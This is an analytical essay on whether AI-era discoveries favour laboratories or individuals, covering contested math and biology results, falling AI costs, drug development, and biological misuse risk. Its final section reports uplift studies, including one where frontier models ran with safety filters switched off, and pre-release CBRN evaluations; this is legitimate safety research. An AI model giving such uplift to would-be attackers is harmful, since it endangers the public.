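The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the flow can blow up when a smooth outside force pushes the fluid. The prize rules allow such a force. OpenAI used 10,000 agents that worked for 88 hours, about a century of machine time in total.

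Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken on the problem after learning which method he and Alpöge were using on a related one, Scientific American reported that day. OpenAI denied it. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), the company said that it had not seen the pair's unpublished work and that nothing Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool in the previous two months could have influenced its model.

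Both sides could be telling the truth about the documents. Rumours were circulating among mathematicians, and if ten approaches look equally promising, someone who hears which one is succeeding can skip the other nine. Ideas spread this way long before AI, but a laboratory with thousands of agents can now act on a rumour in four days.

Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, noted that mathematicians now use the proof assistant Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they write it up properly. Buckmaster had held back a result because Lean had not yet verified it. Waiting for verification is a greater burden for a small team than for a company that can set agents to work on the formalisation.

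Buckmaster and Alpöge proved the stronger theorem. On 20 November they released a proof that the fluid blows up without any outside force. Two people directed the work, but one of them worked for OpenAI's main competitor, so it hardly counts as individuals beating institutions.

A similar dispute arose after Anthropic announced in September that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that a Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought people had probably guided the search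 more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists cannot read them.

There is no public evidence that either company took anything from a customer. Simultaneous discovery is common for important, well-known problems and could explain both cases. But in both, researchers used a company's tool before the company published something close to their work. The researchers can't inspect what happened inside the company, so some scientists will sensibly keep their best ideas away from rented models. Running open-weight models on their own computers would solve that problem, but those models are weaker.

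### What outsiders can solve

In both discoveries that amateurs made, someone had already stated the problem clearly, people could check an answer without trusting whoever produced it, and nobody needed equipment beyond a computer.

Solutions to ciphers are especially easy to check. AFP's *'Mixed feelings': AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) describes how Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Anyone can tell a readable letter from gibberish, and a wrong key almost never produces a readable one. A cipher that swaps each letter for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but by a rough estimate from Shannon's information theory, some 30 letters of text are usually enough to leave only one key that produces sensible English. A solution that reads well for several pages is therefore practically certain to be right.

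These features do not guarantee that an outsider makes the discovery first. When the National Security Agency supplied "seed" numbers for elliptic-curve cryptography standards that the United States adopted in 2000, it did not explain where they came from, and some people suspected a backdoor. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, had offered a bounty for the answer for three years, and people had searched for a joke phrase that an NSA employee remembered using. In October an unreleased Claude model found, in under half an hour, that the numbers came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Anyone can confirm this by running the generator and comparing the output, as Valsorda did. Half an hour of computing costs little, so Anthropic's advantage here was its model, or simply thinking to ask it, and had little to do with the company's size.

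Institutions are more clearly useful for checking and improving a result. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, but on 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found arrangements in which it grows faster than he conjectured. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Mathematicians used related techniques to solve other important problems within days and substantially improved the result within weeks. An isolated amateur with the same answer might have waited much longer for anyone to read it.

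The same happened with two problems in computer science. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Researchers had long assumed that no method could take substantially fewer than n² steps, and used this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard too. An internal Anthropic model found a faster method, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the proof for *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992, which for a trillion numbers saves about 2% of the steps, before counting overheads. It took specialists to see that the result is very important in theory, though useless in practice.

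Claude's agents could find the enzyme system because other people had already put the DNA sequences into databases. Its function was still unknown in early October because learning what it does takes laboratory experiments.

At least three of the ten discoveries had a rival close behind or alongside: the CRISPR-like system, the first Navier–Stokes proof and, if Masullo's draft holds up, the Riemann hypothesis. That share is closer to the rate for famous historical inventions than to the few per cent for ordinary papers. But ten is a small sample, and disputes attract publicity, so discoveries with rivals are more likely to become famous.

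### The attempts nobody counts

Famous successes are a poor sample of what people attempt with AI, because companies choose what to announce. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October, which mathematicians call "The Drop", but the number of problems its models failed to solve would be just as informative. Anthropic did publish Sumner's 650 failed ideas, because the work eventually succeeded. The companies also have money at stake. Maier points out that Alpöge's announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though Alpöge says the cynical explanation of the timing is false.

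Amateurs who fail leave even less of a record, because most people with a failed proof don't post it, and those who do rarely make the news. Logan (2025), a Montana Tech graduate, did post his. He spent a year on what he described as a complete Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, then put it on Lean's discussion forum for others to test. Experts there said it could not compile.

Terence Tao keeps a public ledger of AI contributions to Erdős problems, which is a better source than headlines because it also covers small results. It separates full solutions from partial ones and from cases where AI only found an answer in the existing literature, which is useful but not a discovery. Tao cautions that people seldom report failures, so the ledger cannot be used to calculate a success rate for amateurs or companies.

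The press is biased in the other direction, because an amateur who beats the professionals makes a better story than an employee doing his job. The Korea Daily's headline about the Riemann proof, which featured a dropout and three words, is an extreme case. If companies advertise their own work and newspapers look for amateurs, companies and amateurs will be overrepresented among famous discoveries, and the ordinary academics who use AI every day will be underrepresented.

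Wrong answers are also hard to detect. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes models that cite a published theorem but overstate what it proves, or bury the crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. An expert may catch this after hours of reading. An amateur usually can't, so they must ask an expert to spend those hours on one of many doubtful proofs. Lean removes most of this difficulty in mathematics, which is one reason to expect amateurs to do better there than in history or medicine.

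### Falling costs and the laboratories' lead

The advantage of large laboratories would matter less if everyone could soon afford the same results. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If research costs fell at the same rate, a result that cost $1,000,000 today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $455 in three.

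Costs on one benchmark fell much faster than the average of 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop, whereas a 13-fold annual decline would give about 47-fold over 18 months. The cost of a particular kind of research could therefore fall much faster or slower than the average. Benchmark questions are also short and have known answers, while a research run involves many dead ends, and the cost of having experts check the result doesn't fall with the price of computing.

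Sumner's agents wrote 31 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, which would cost about $1,550 at $50 per million. The full cost would be higher, because agents also read a great deal and that is charged separately. Still, a determined amateur could probably have paid for it if Anthropic had been selling the model.

*Absolute capability* is what an actor can do at all, and it is rising very quickly for individuals. A person with an AI subscription can now solve problems that no amateur could have solved in 2024. *Relative capability* is what an actor can do before or better than its rivals. Falling AI prices do not necessarily improve an individual's relative capability, because laboratories pay less too.

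The laboratories' lead can be measured in time. If a result costs C today and somebody can spend B, the wait in years until they can afford it is

ln(C / B) / ln 13

A university group with $50,000 would wait about 14 months to afford a result that costs $1 million today, and an individual with $1,000 would wait about 2.7 years. But after 2.7 years, a laboratory still spending $1 million on each problem could afford research that would cost $1 billion at today's prices. The individual could do far more than before but would still be 2.7 years behind. The wait would be shorter if prices fell faster, but if they fell only 3-fold a year, the individual would wait more than six years.

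The lead comes from early access as well as money, because the strongest models are not for sale at first. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten mathematical advances by an unreleased model called Astra, including solutions to three more Erdős problems. By the autumn, anyone could pay to use GPT-6 Astra, apparently the same model or a closely related one. The public got access a few months at most after OpenAI had used it, but by then OpenAI had already made some of the easiest discoveries.

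Open-weight models take a little longer because the best ones, which are Chinese, are some months behind the best models from American companies. In early December the leading one, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published its parameters on 4 November. Someone who will only use an open-weight model has to wait for a laboratory to release the model it has been using and then for other companies to match it.

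A lead of a few months matters a great deal for things only the first person can have, such as a prize, a patent or credit for a theorem. It matters much less to someone who needs the result itself, such as a historian who wants to read an encrypted letter that a company could have decoded in July.

Individuals also compete with one another. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that AI users had cracked most of the ciphers on it since mid-September. When a stronger model is released to everyone on the same day, the people who benefit are those who already know of a good problem and try the model on it that week. A month later, the well-known lists of problems may be nearly empty, and the next discovery has to begin with someone noticing a problem that nobody has written down.

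## From discovery to benefit

A historian who decodes an old letter can read it the same afternoon, but most discoveries need far more work before anyone benefits. The discoverer often has neither the skill nor the money to do this work, which is called development. Jewkes left development out of his count of inventions, but development largely determines who gains from a breakthrough and how soon.

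### Three stages of penicillin

In September 1928 Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist at St Mary's Hospital in London, came back from holiday and found a mould in one of his culture dishes, with the bacteria around it dying. He grew more of the mould, found that its fluid killed many dangerous bacteria without seeming to harm animals, and published the result in 1929. The discovery needed only an ordinary hospital laboratory, some luck and a person who knew enough about bacteria to notice the dish was unusual. But penicillin broke down when Fleming's assistants tried to concentrate it, and he never tested whether it would cure an infected animal.

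About ten years later Ernst Chain, a biochemist in Howard Florey's pathology department at Oxford, came across Fleming's paper while reading about substances that kill bacteria. Chain and a colleague, Norman Heatley, worked out how to purify penicillin by moving it from water into a solvent and back again, which left most of the impurities behind. On 25 May 1940 the team gave eight mice a lethal dose of bacteria and treated four of them. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the treated mice were alive. In February 1941 the team treated Albert Alexander, a policeman with a severe infection. He improved for several days, but they ran out of penicillin, even after recovering some from his urine, and he died in March. This stage needed animals, money from the Rockefeller Foundation, and a head of department who could keep chemists and doctors working together on one uncertain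 project.

A university department could not make enough penicillin, and British companies were busy with the war. In July 1941 Florey and Heatley flew to the United States, where the staff of a Department of Agriculture laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, already knew a lot about growing moulds. They fed the mould on corn steep liquor, a by-product of making starch, which raised the yield about tenfold. In 1943 they found a much better strain on a cantaloupe from a local market. The government coordinated the work and chose about twenty companies to make the drug. Pfizer opened a plant with deep fermentation tanks in Brooklyn in March 1944. American production rose more than 300-fold, from 21 billion units in 1943 to about 6.8 trillion in 1945. This stage needed engineers, steel and the army as a customer for everything the factories could make.

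Fleming, Florey and Chain shared a Nobel prize for penicillin in 1945, but nobody from Peoria or Pfizer did. One organisation can sometimes handle more than one stage. Du Pont both discovered nylon and manufactured it, but it already owned chemical plants, unlike St Mary's Hospital, where Fleming worked.

### Which stages AI shortens

AI would probably have saved a good part of the ten years in which hardly anyone worked on penicillin. In an hour, a language model can search the literature for neglected substances that kill bacteria, and it could have suggested ways to purify penicillin. It would have helped much less with making enough of the drug for Alexander or building the tanks.

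Trials are now a much larger obstacle than they were for Florey. A handful of patients was enough to show that penicillin worked, because most of them would otherwise have died. Most new drugs have smaller effects. By the usual statistical standards, a trial needs about 3,200 patients in each group to show that a drug cuts the death rate from 10% to 8%. If the drug cut it to 6%, about 720 per group would be enough. AI could therefore shorten trials by finding more effective drugs or identifying the patients most likely to respond, but researchers would still have to recruit patients and wait for the outcomes.

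Suppose a drug takes three years to reach human trials and another seven to get through them and win approval. If AI makes the early work ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3. Making the early work instantaneous would save only about four more months. AI could do more by improving a drug's chance of success, since about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved. Doubling the success rate would halve the number of candidates companies must test in humans for each approved drug, even if trials took as long as before.

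Developing a discovery into a drug can take decades. R&D World describes Lotte Bjerre Knudsen of the Danish company Novo Nordisk as one of the scientists who spent more than three decades turning the biology of GLP-1, a gut hormone, into the drugs Ozempic and Wegovy. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that many parts of drug development are limited more by policy and operational bottlenecks than by scientific ability.

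In *AI won't fix a broken system* (2026), the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth cites an estimate that American scientists spend about 45% of their time on administration, and argues that faster tools won't fix this. AI may help more than Requarth allows, because much administration is writing. But if every applicant can write a grant proposal in a day, funders will receive more proposals and still have the same amount of money.

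### More ideas than laboratories can test

A survey from September 2026 suggests that many scientists have already reached this point. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about how AI had changed their work. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as running experiments or collecting data.

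These are scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the researchers recruited them through online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Among scientists who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of it checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them checking is left with just over five.

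A growing backlog need not be a bad sign. Suppose a laboratory can test ten ideas a year and one idea in ten is right. With only ten ideas, it can expect one success. If AI gives it fifty, it can expect five to be right, and a ranking that puts three of those in the top ten would triple its successes without more experiments. The value of the extra ideas therefore depends on how well the laboratory can rank them. The survey did not measure the quality of the hypotheses, and *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. A ranking that rewards feasibility could easily push researchers further toward safe projects.

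Robots could increase the number of experiments, but James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that existing systems are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive.

Studies by two other AI companies point the same way. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed about 207,000 research sessions. Its lead authors include Benjamin Jones, the economist who proposed the burden of knowledge. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), researchers barely used Claude for the fifth of tasks that AI is least able to do, which includes most physical work. The study also estimates that today's AI could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and that output could reach 15 or 16 times its old level if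 AI did every step that needs no physical work. These scenarios depend on the assumptions of an economic model. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) adds that laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study, found that reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average academic scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. In its survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All the scientists in the study had signed up for a ChatGPT plan, so the survey is weak evidence of what scientists in general expect.

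### One protein design in nine

A result from November 2026 shows how far AI can now go before laboratory work begins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins using reasoning and code. The main experiment was on minibinders, very small proteins that stick to a chosen spot on a larger one and may block it from working. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reports that a partner company, Onava, made and tested 322 designs against five human proteins and found evidence of binding for 35 of them (10.9%).

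An 11% success rate is very useful. If each design has that chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 20 of them has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that works. Before AI, researchers often had to screen huge collections of random proteins to find a binder. But only laboratory tests could show which 35 of the 322 designs worked, and the rate probably differs between targets, so a harder one might need hundreds of tests. Specialist biology programs also still handled some key steps.

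Besides binding its target, a drug has to reach the right tissue, survive there long enough and avoid harming the patient. Approved antibodies already block at least three of the five proteins: PD-L1, VEGF-A and IL-17A. To benefit patients, a new binder for one of these would have to beat an existing drug in trials or be much cheaper.

### Hurricane forecasts

Public institutions can sometimes start using a discovery almost at once. The US National Hurricane Center began using a Google DeepMind model in its official forecasts in 2025, and by the end of that season it was one of the best models at predicting storms' paths and strength, according to *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026). Conventional models solve equations for the physics of the atmosphere, while DeepMind's finds patterns in thousands of past storms. In October 2026, conventional models first showed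 Hurricane Isaias heading towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore near Destin.

Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that from the start of the season to 6 September, the model beat the center's own forecasts of storms' paths by as much as 30% five days ahead and roughly matched its forecasts of their strength.

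The center could adopt the model quickly because checking it is easy. Forecasters can see within days which forecast of a storm was right, and they can run a new model beside the old ones without depending on it. They still decide what to tell the public. A model's forecasts can swing from one run to the next, as DeepMind's did at first with Hurricane Lowell near Hawaii. The center gives up some accuracy for steadier forecasts because officials can't order and cancel evacuations every six hours.

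Michael Lowry, a hurricane expert who used to advise the center, told Meszaros that most of the people developing these models are software engineers, not meteorologists. So outsiders made the advance, though they worked for one of the richest companies in the world. They also needed the center, which had the public's trust and people who could turn a predicted path into a warning. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (August 2026) reports that the model could give an extra day of warning and that the company is releasing it openly. Other countries' weather services can so use it without building their own.

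### Quick fields and slow ones

People can use a discovery soonest when it is easy to test and mistakes are easy to undo. A programmer who finds a faster way to sort data can test it on a computer and send it to every user the same night, then withdraw it the next morning if it fails. Mathematicians can build on a proof as soon as Lean has checked it, and they built on some of the results of 2026 within weeks.

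Mathematicians may use a new result long before it benefits anyone else. Pierre de Fermat stated a theorem about prime numbers in 1640, and it had little practical use until 1977, when Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman based a method of encryption on it.

AI is also easier to train where its answers are easy to check, which cpwalker thinks is why it has progressed so quickly in mathematics. Fields where results can already be used quickly will therefore tend to get better AI too, and the gap between them and laboratory science may widen for a while.

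New materials are usually slow to bring benefits because somebody has to manufacture them. John Goodenough's group at Oxford found a good cathode for lithium-ion batteries in 1980, Akira Yoshino at the Japanese company Asahi Kasei built a working prototype in 1985, and Sony began selling the batteries in 1991. AI could have suggested the cathode sooner and simulated some of the chemistry, but it could not have shown by calculation alone that a factory could make millions of batteries that were safe to carry in a pocket. Medicine has the same problem, and regulators also rightly require evidence from patients.

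### Who would benefit

Wide access to AI will probably spread benefits through a very large number of small users. A doctor can search the literature on a rare disease, and a three-person company can design a protein and pay a contract laboratory to test it. Most of these uses won't be breakthroughs, but together they could be worth more than a few famous ones. Innovators also tend to keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948, with most of the rest going to consumers.

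The opposite forecast is also reasonable. When ideas become plentiful, whoever owns the things needed to use them gains bargaining power. If fifty groups have promising drugs for the same disease and only three companies can afford large trials, those companies choose which drugs go ahead and can demand favourable terms. AI companies can also decide who gets their best models. In its article on protein design, Anthropic said it was blocking life-science tasks in its most capable model and planned an access programme for scientists. There may be good safety reasons for this, but it lets a company decide which biologists can use the strongest tool. R&D World reports that Anthropic would not say what it would do with promising drug candidates of its own.

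The benefits of a product can spread widely even when its production is concentrated. About twenty companies made America's wartime penicillin. The price fell from about $20 a dose in 1943 to about 55 cents in 1946 because the companies competed and none of them controlled the drug itself. A single firm with a patent on an equally good drug could have charged far more. So whether several organisations can test and make a new product matters more than whether an individual could.

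By paying for testing, governments can affect whether discoveries lead to benefits. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes checking the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. Shared laboratories that test outsiders' designs for a modest fee would help small groups most, since large companies already have their own laboratories.

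The forecast of wide benefits would be more credible if small companies, hospitals and universities started a growing share of clinical trials, testing candidates they had designed with public or open-weight models. Falling prices at contract laboratories would also support it. Hurricane forecasting offers an earlier test, because researchers could see within a few seasons whether warnings improve in poorer countries that adopt DeepMind's open model.

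The forecast of concentration would look more likely to be right if AI companies bought laboratories, ran their own trials and kept their best biology models for themselves and a few partners. High prices would also be strong evidence for it, particularly if they persisted after several AI-designed drugs for the same disease had reached the market. Large drug companies selling most AI-designed drugs would be weaker evidence, because they already buy many of their drugs from smaller firms.

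## What small actors could do with AI for harm

The slow work of turning a discovery into a usable product also protects people, because weapons need it too. Someone who has grown a deadly microbe does not yet have a weapon, much as Alexander Fleming did not have a medicine when he noticed the mould. AI would make individuals and small groups more dangerous if it helped them through stages of this work that used to require an organisation.

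Evidence about who makes breakthroughs is only indirectly relevant to misuse, because a harmful act usually doesn't have to be new. The second person to attack a hospital's computers with a known method can do as much damage as the first. What people can do in absolute terms therefore matters most for misuse, and that is increasing fast even for individuals who stay years behind the laboratories.

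Relative capability matters when the victim can respond. A flaw in a program is useless to an attacker once the owner has fixed it, so attackers and defenders race to find it. Biological attacks are less of a race, because knowing about a disease doesn't make anyone immune to it.

### A cult with money and staff

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo ran the most extensive non-state biological weapons programme yet uncovered, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in three other countries. It spent millions of dollars on its weapons programmes. The head of the biological work had studied veterinary medicine and then done doctoral research in virology.

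The Aum cult tried several times in the early 1990s to spread a toxin and a bacterium in and around Tokyo, and apparently harmed nobody. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves did not fall ill. Bleek thinks that Aum probably never had a harmful strain of either microbe, and that even with one it would have failed at several later stages.

Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), which draws on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said people need "a hands-on feel" for growing bacteria (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's head of biological work was used to working with viruses and lacked that experience. Aum did better with chemistry, and in 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people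 and injuring hundreds.

*Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concluded that biological weapons may be much harder for terrorists to make than many people had claimed. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, reached a similar conclusion and decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

But Aum was also badly run. Asahara changed priorities on a whim, and members were equally keen on plasma guns and earthquake machines. In 1990, when police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Bleek blames bungling about as much as the difficulty of the task, so a better-organised group might get further, though nobody can tell how much further from only one well-documented case of this size.

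### Why recipes were not enough for states

The Soviet Union had thousands of scientists and still found it hard to move production of a weapon from one site to another. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons programmes at George Mason University, gives the example of an anthrax weapon designed at a Russian institute. The institute sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, but the staff there could not make the weapon until a team of its designers came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took another three years.

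Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes the delay to *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people learn through practice and contact with experts and can't get from written instructions. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not realise they have it, and some to a team as a whole, which loses it when the members separate. On this view, AI mostly supplies explicit knowledge, which was never the main obstacle, and a beginner can't tell when its instructions are wrong.

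Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) found in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that how a bioweapons programme organised its work could also help or wreck it. This was true of the small South African programme and Aum as well as the American and Soviet programmes. Secrecy makes work harder to organise well, because people hiding from the police can't freely share what they know.

This is the strongest historical evidence that serious biological harm has needed a functioning institution. But it comes mainly from programmes that wanted large quantities of reliable weapons, and a terrorist might settle for much less. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience offers little protection. All three work at SecureBio, an organisation that tries to prevent such attacks.

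### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to two American senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The postal service closed a sorting centre in Washington for more than two years.

After seven years, 600,000 hours of work and more than 10,000 interviews, the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the US Army's infectious-disease institute, sent the 2001 anthrax letters. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) argues that he acted alone. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence.

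Some of that evidence is disputed. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports that an expert committee could not say definitively where the spores came from based on the scientific evidence alone. According to Arab News, the committee also could not determine what skills the sender needed. Investigators had spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before ruling him out.

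If the FBI was right, Ivins had no accomplices, but he did have the support of an institution. The army employed him and gave him a laboratory, and he kept the batch of spores that investigators traced the letters to. On that account, the army supported his work without knowing he was preparing the letters, much as Andrew Wiles's universities supported him without knowing he was working on Fermat's Last Theorem. Because Ivins had no team to manage or keep quiet, he avoided the organisational problems that defeated Aum.

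Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill but lacked the expertise, which Bruce Ivins already had. Very few people have both the intent and the expertise, and that has probably protected the public better than any law.

### More people who could do it

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei argues that the ability and the motive to cause mass harm may be negatively correlated, and he worries that AI will remove the protection this provides. Someone able to start a plague probably has a doctorate, a career and a lot to lose, while a violent loner usually lacks the discipline to learn the work. A powerful model could give the loner a virologist's ability by guiding him through a long process and correcting his mistakes, much as a technician talks somebody through a computer repair.

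In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general argument by comparing inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most are white (beneficial) or grey (a mix of good and harm). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thought humanity had avoided black balls so far mostly by luck. Nuclear weapons, for example, happen to need scarce materials and large factories. If people had been able to make them at home, cities might not have survived.

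Bostrom hypothesizes that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually draw a black ball from the urn, and that devastation will then be extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at policing and international cooperation. He does not claim to have proved this. The urn metaphor also leaves out that inventions can protect against one another, since a vaccine may come out before the disease it stops. But if discoveries come once the groundwork exists, a single cautious laboratory can't delay a devastating one for long.

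Both arguments rest on simple arithmetic about numbers of people. If each of N capable people has a chance p of attacking in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| People able to do it | If p is one in a million | If p is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

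If each person capable of causing serious harm with AI has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, increasing the number of capable people from a thousand to a million raises the chance that at least one of them does from 0.1% to 63%. But nobody knows the individual probability to within a factor of a hundred. If it were one in a hundred million, the chance with a million capable people would be only 1%.

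The formula assumes above all that people act independently, but people who commit atrocities often imitate one another or respond to the same events. Suppose p is zero in 99 years out of 100 and one in 10,000 in the remaining year, perhaps because a violent movement has become fashionable. The average is still one in a million, so a million capable people would still be expected to produce about a hundred attackers over a century. But attacks would occur in only about 1% of years instead of 63%, with all the attackers coming in the bad year. Whether people act independently therefore affects how attacks bunch together, which matters a great deal for a society that has to cope with them.

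The formula also counts attempts rather than successes. Aum attacked repeatedly and failed each time. If one attempt in twenty succeeded, the 63% would fall to about 5%. The formula also treats everyone as equally likely to attack, whereas Amodei argues that the people who gain the ability through AI would be more dangerous on average than the experts who already had it.

Amodei thinks the best objection to worrying about AI-assisted biological attacks is that people able to carry one out may not want to. A disturbed person may not have the patience for months of careful work, and disease is a poor weapon for someone who wants to hurt particular people or look like a soldier. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes possible. But he notes that ideological terrorists do plan patiently, and that even if the motive is very rare, one person who has it could be enough.

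### Testing beginners in a laboratory

Researchers can measure one part of this, how much AI helps an untrained person. They call it *uplift*, meaning how much better someone does with AI than a similar person does with other resources such as the internet.

The most realistic evidence comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory near Boston. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The tasks represented the steps of making a virus, using a harmless one. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters for dangerous answers switched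 off.

Only four of the 77 people with AI completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and got further through nearly every step, but none of the differences in task success was statistically significant across all participants. Combining the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

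The trial is weaker evidence of safety than the headline suggests. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, and with so few successes they had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The trial lasted only eight weeks, and the models it tested are now well over a year old. On the other hand, participants did not have to find a laboratory or materials, hide their work, or combine the steps into one project.

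People do far better with AI when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 beginners worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four tests that had expert results. The models alone often did better still, so people were not getting the most out of them.

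Tacit knowledge is the obvious explanation for the difference between 4.16 and 1.4, and the trial partly supports it. Both groups called YouTube their most helpful resource, ahead of any model, presumably because a video shows what to do with your hands. But more than half of the people without AI kept human cells alive and growing, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. Beginners struggled more with a task that depended on choosing the right materials, and the models often chose the wrong ones.

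*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice and that their accuracy has risen since. If wrong answers were a large part of what held people back in 2025, the result will not last, whereas a limit caused by poor manual skill would last longer.

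Machines may eventually do some of the hands-on lab work too. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai where agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment. Its users need less skill because the expertise of the people who built it is already part of the system. Staff still had to prepare chemicals and deal with breakdowns, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells. The work does not show that a beginner could do anything dangerous.

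### What companies measure before release

AI companies run their own trials, which are mostly small. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested its models might double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists increases of 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. These figures come from written plans, which are easier for AI to improve than laboratory work. Anthropic released Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because of these results.

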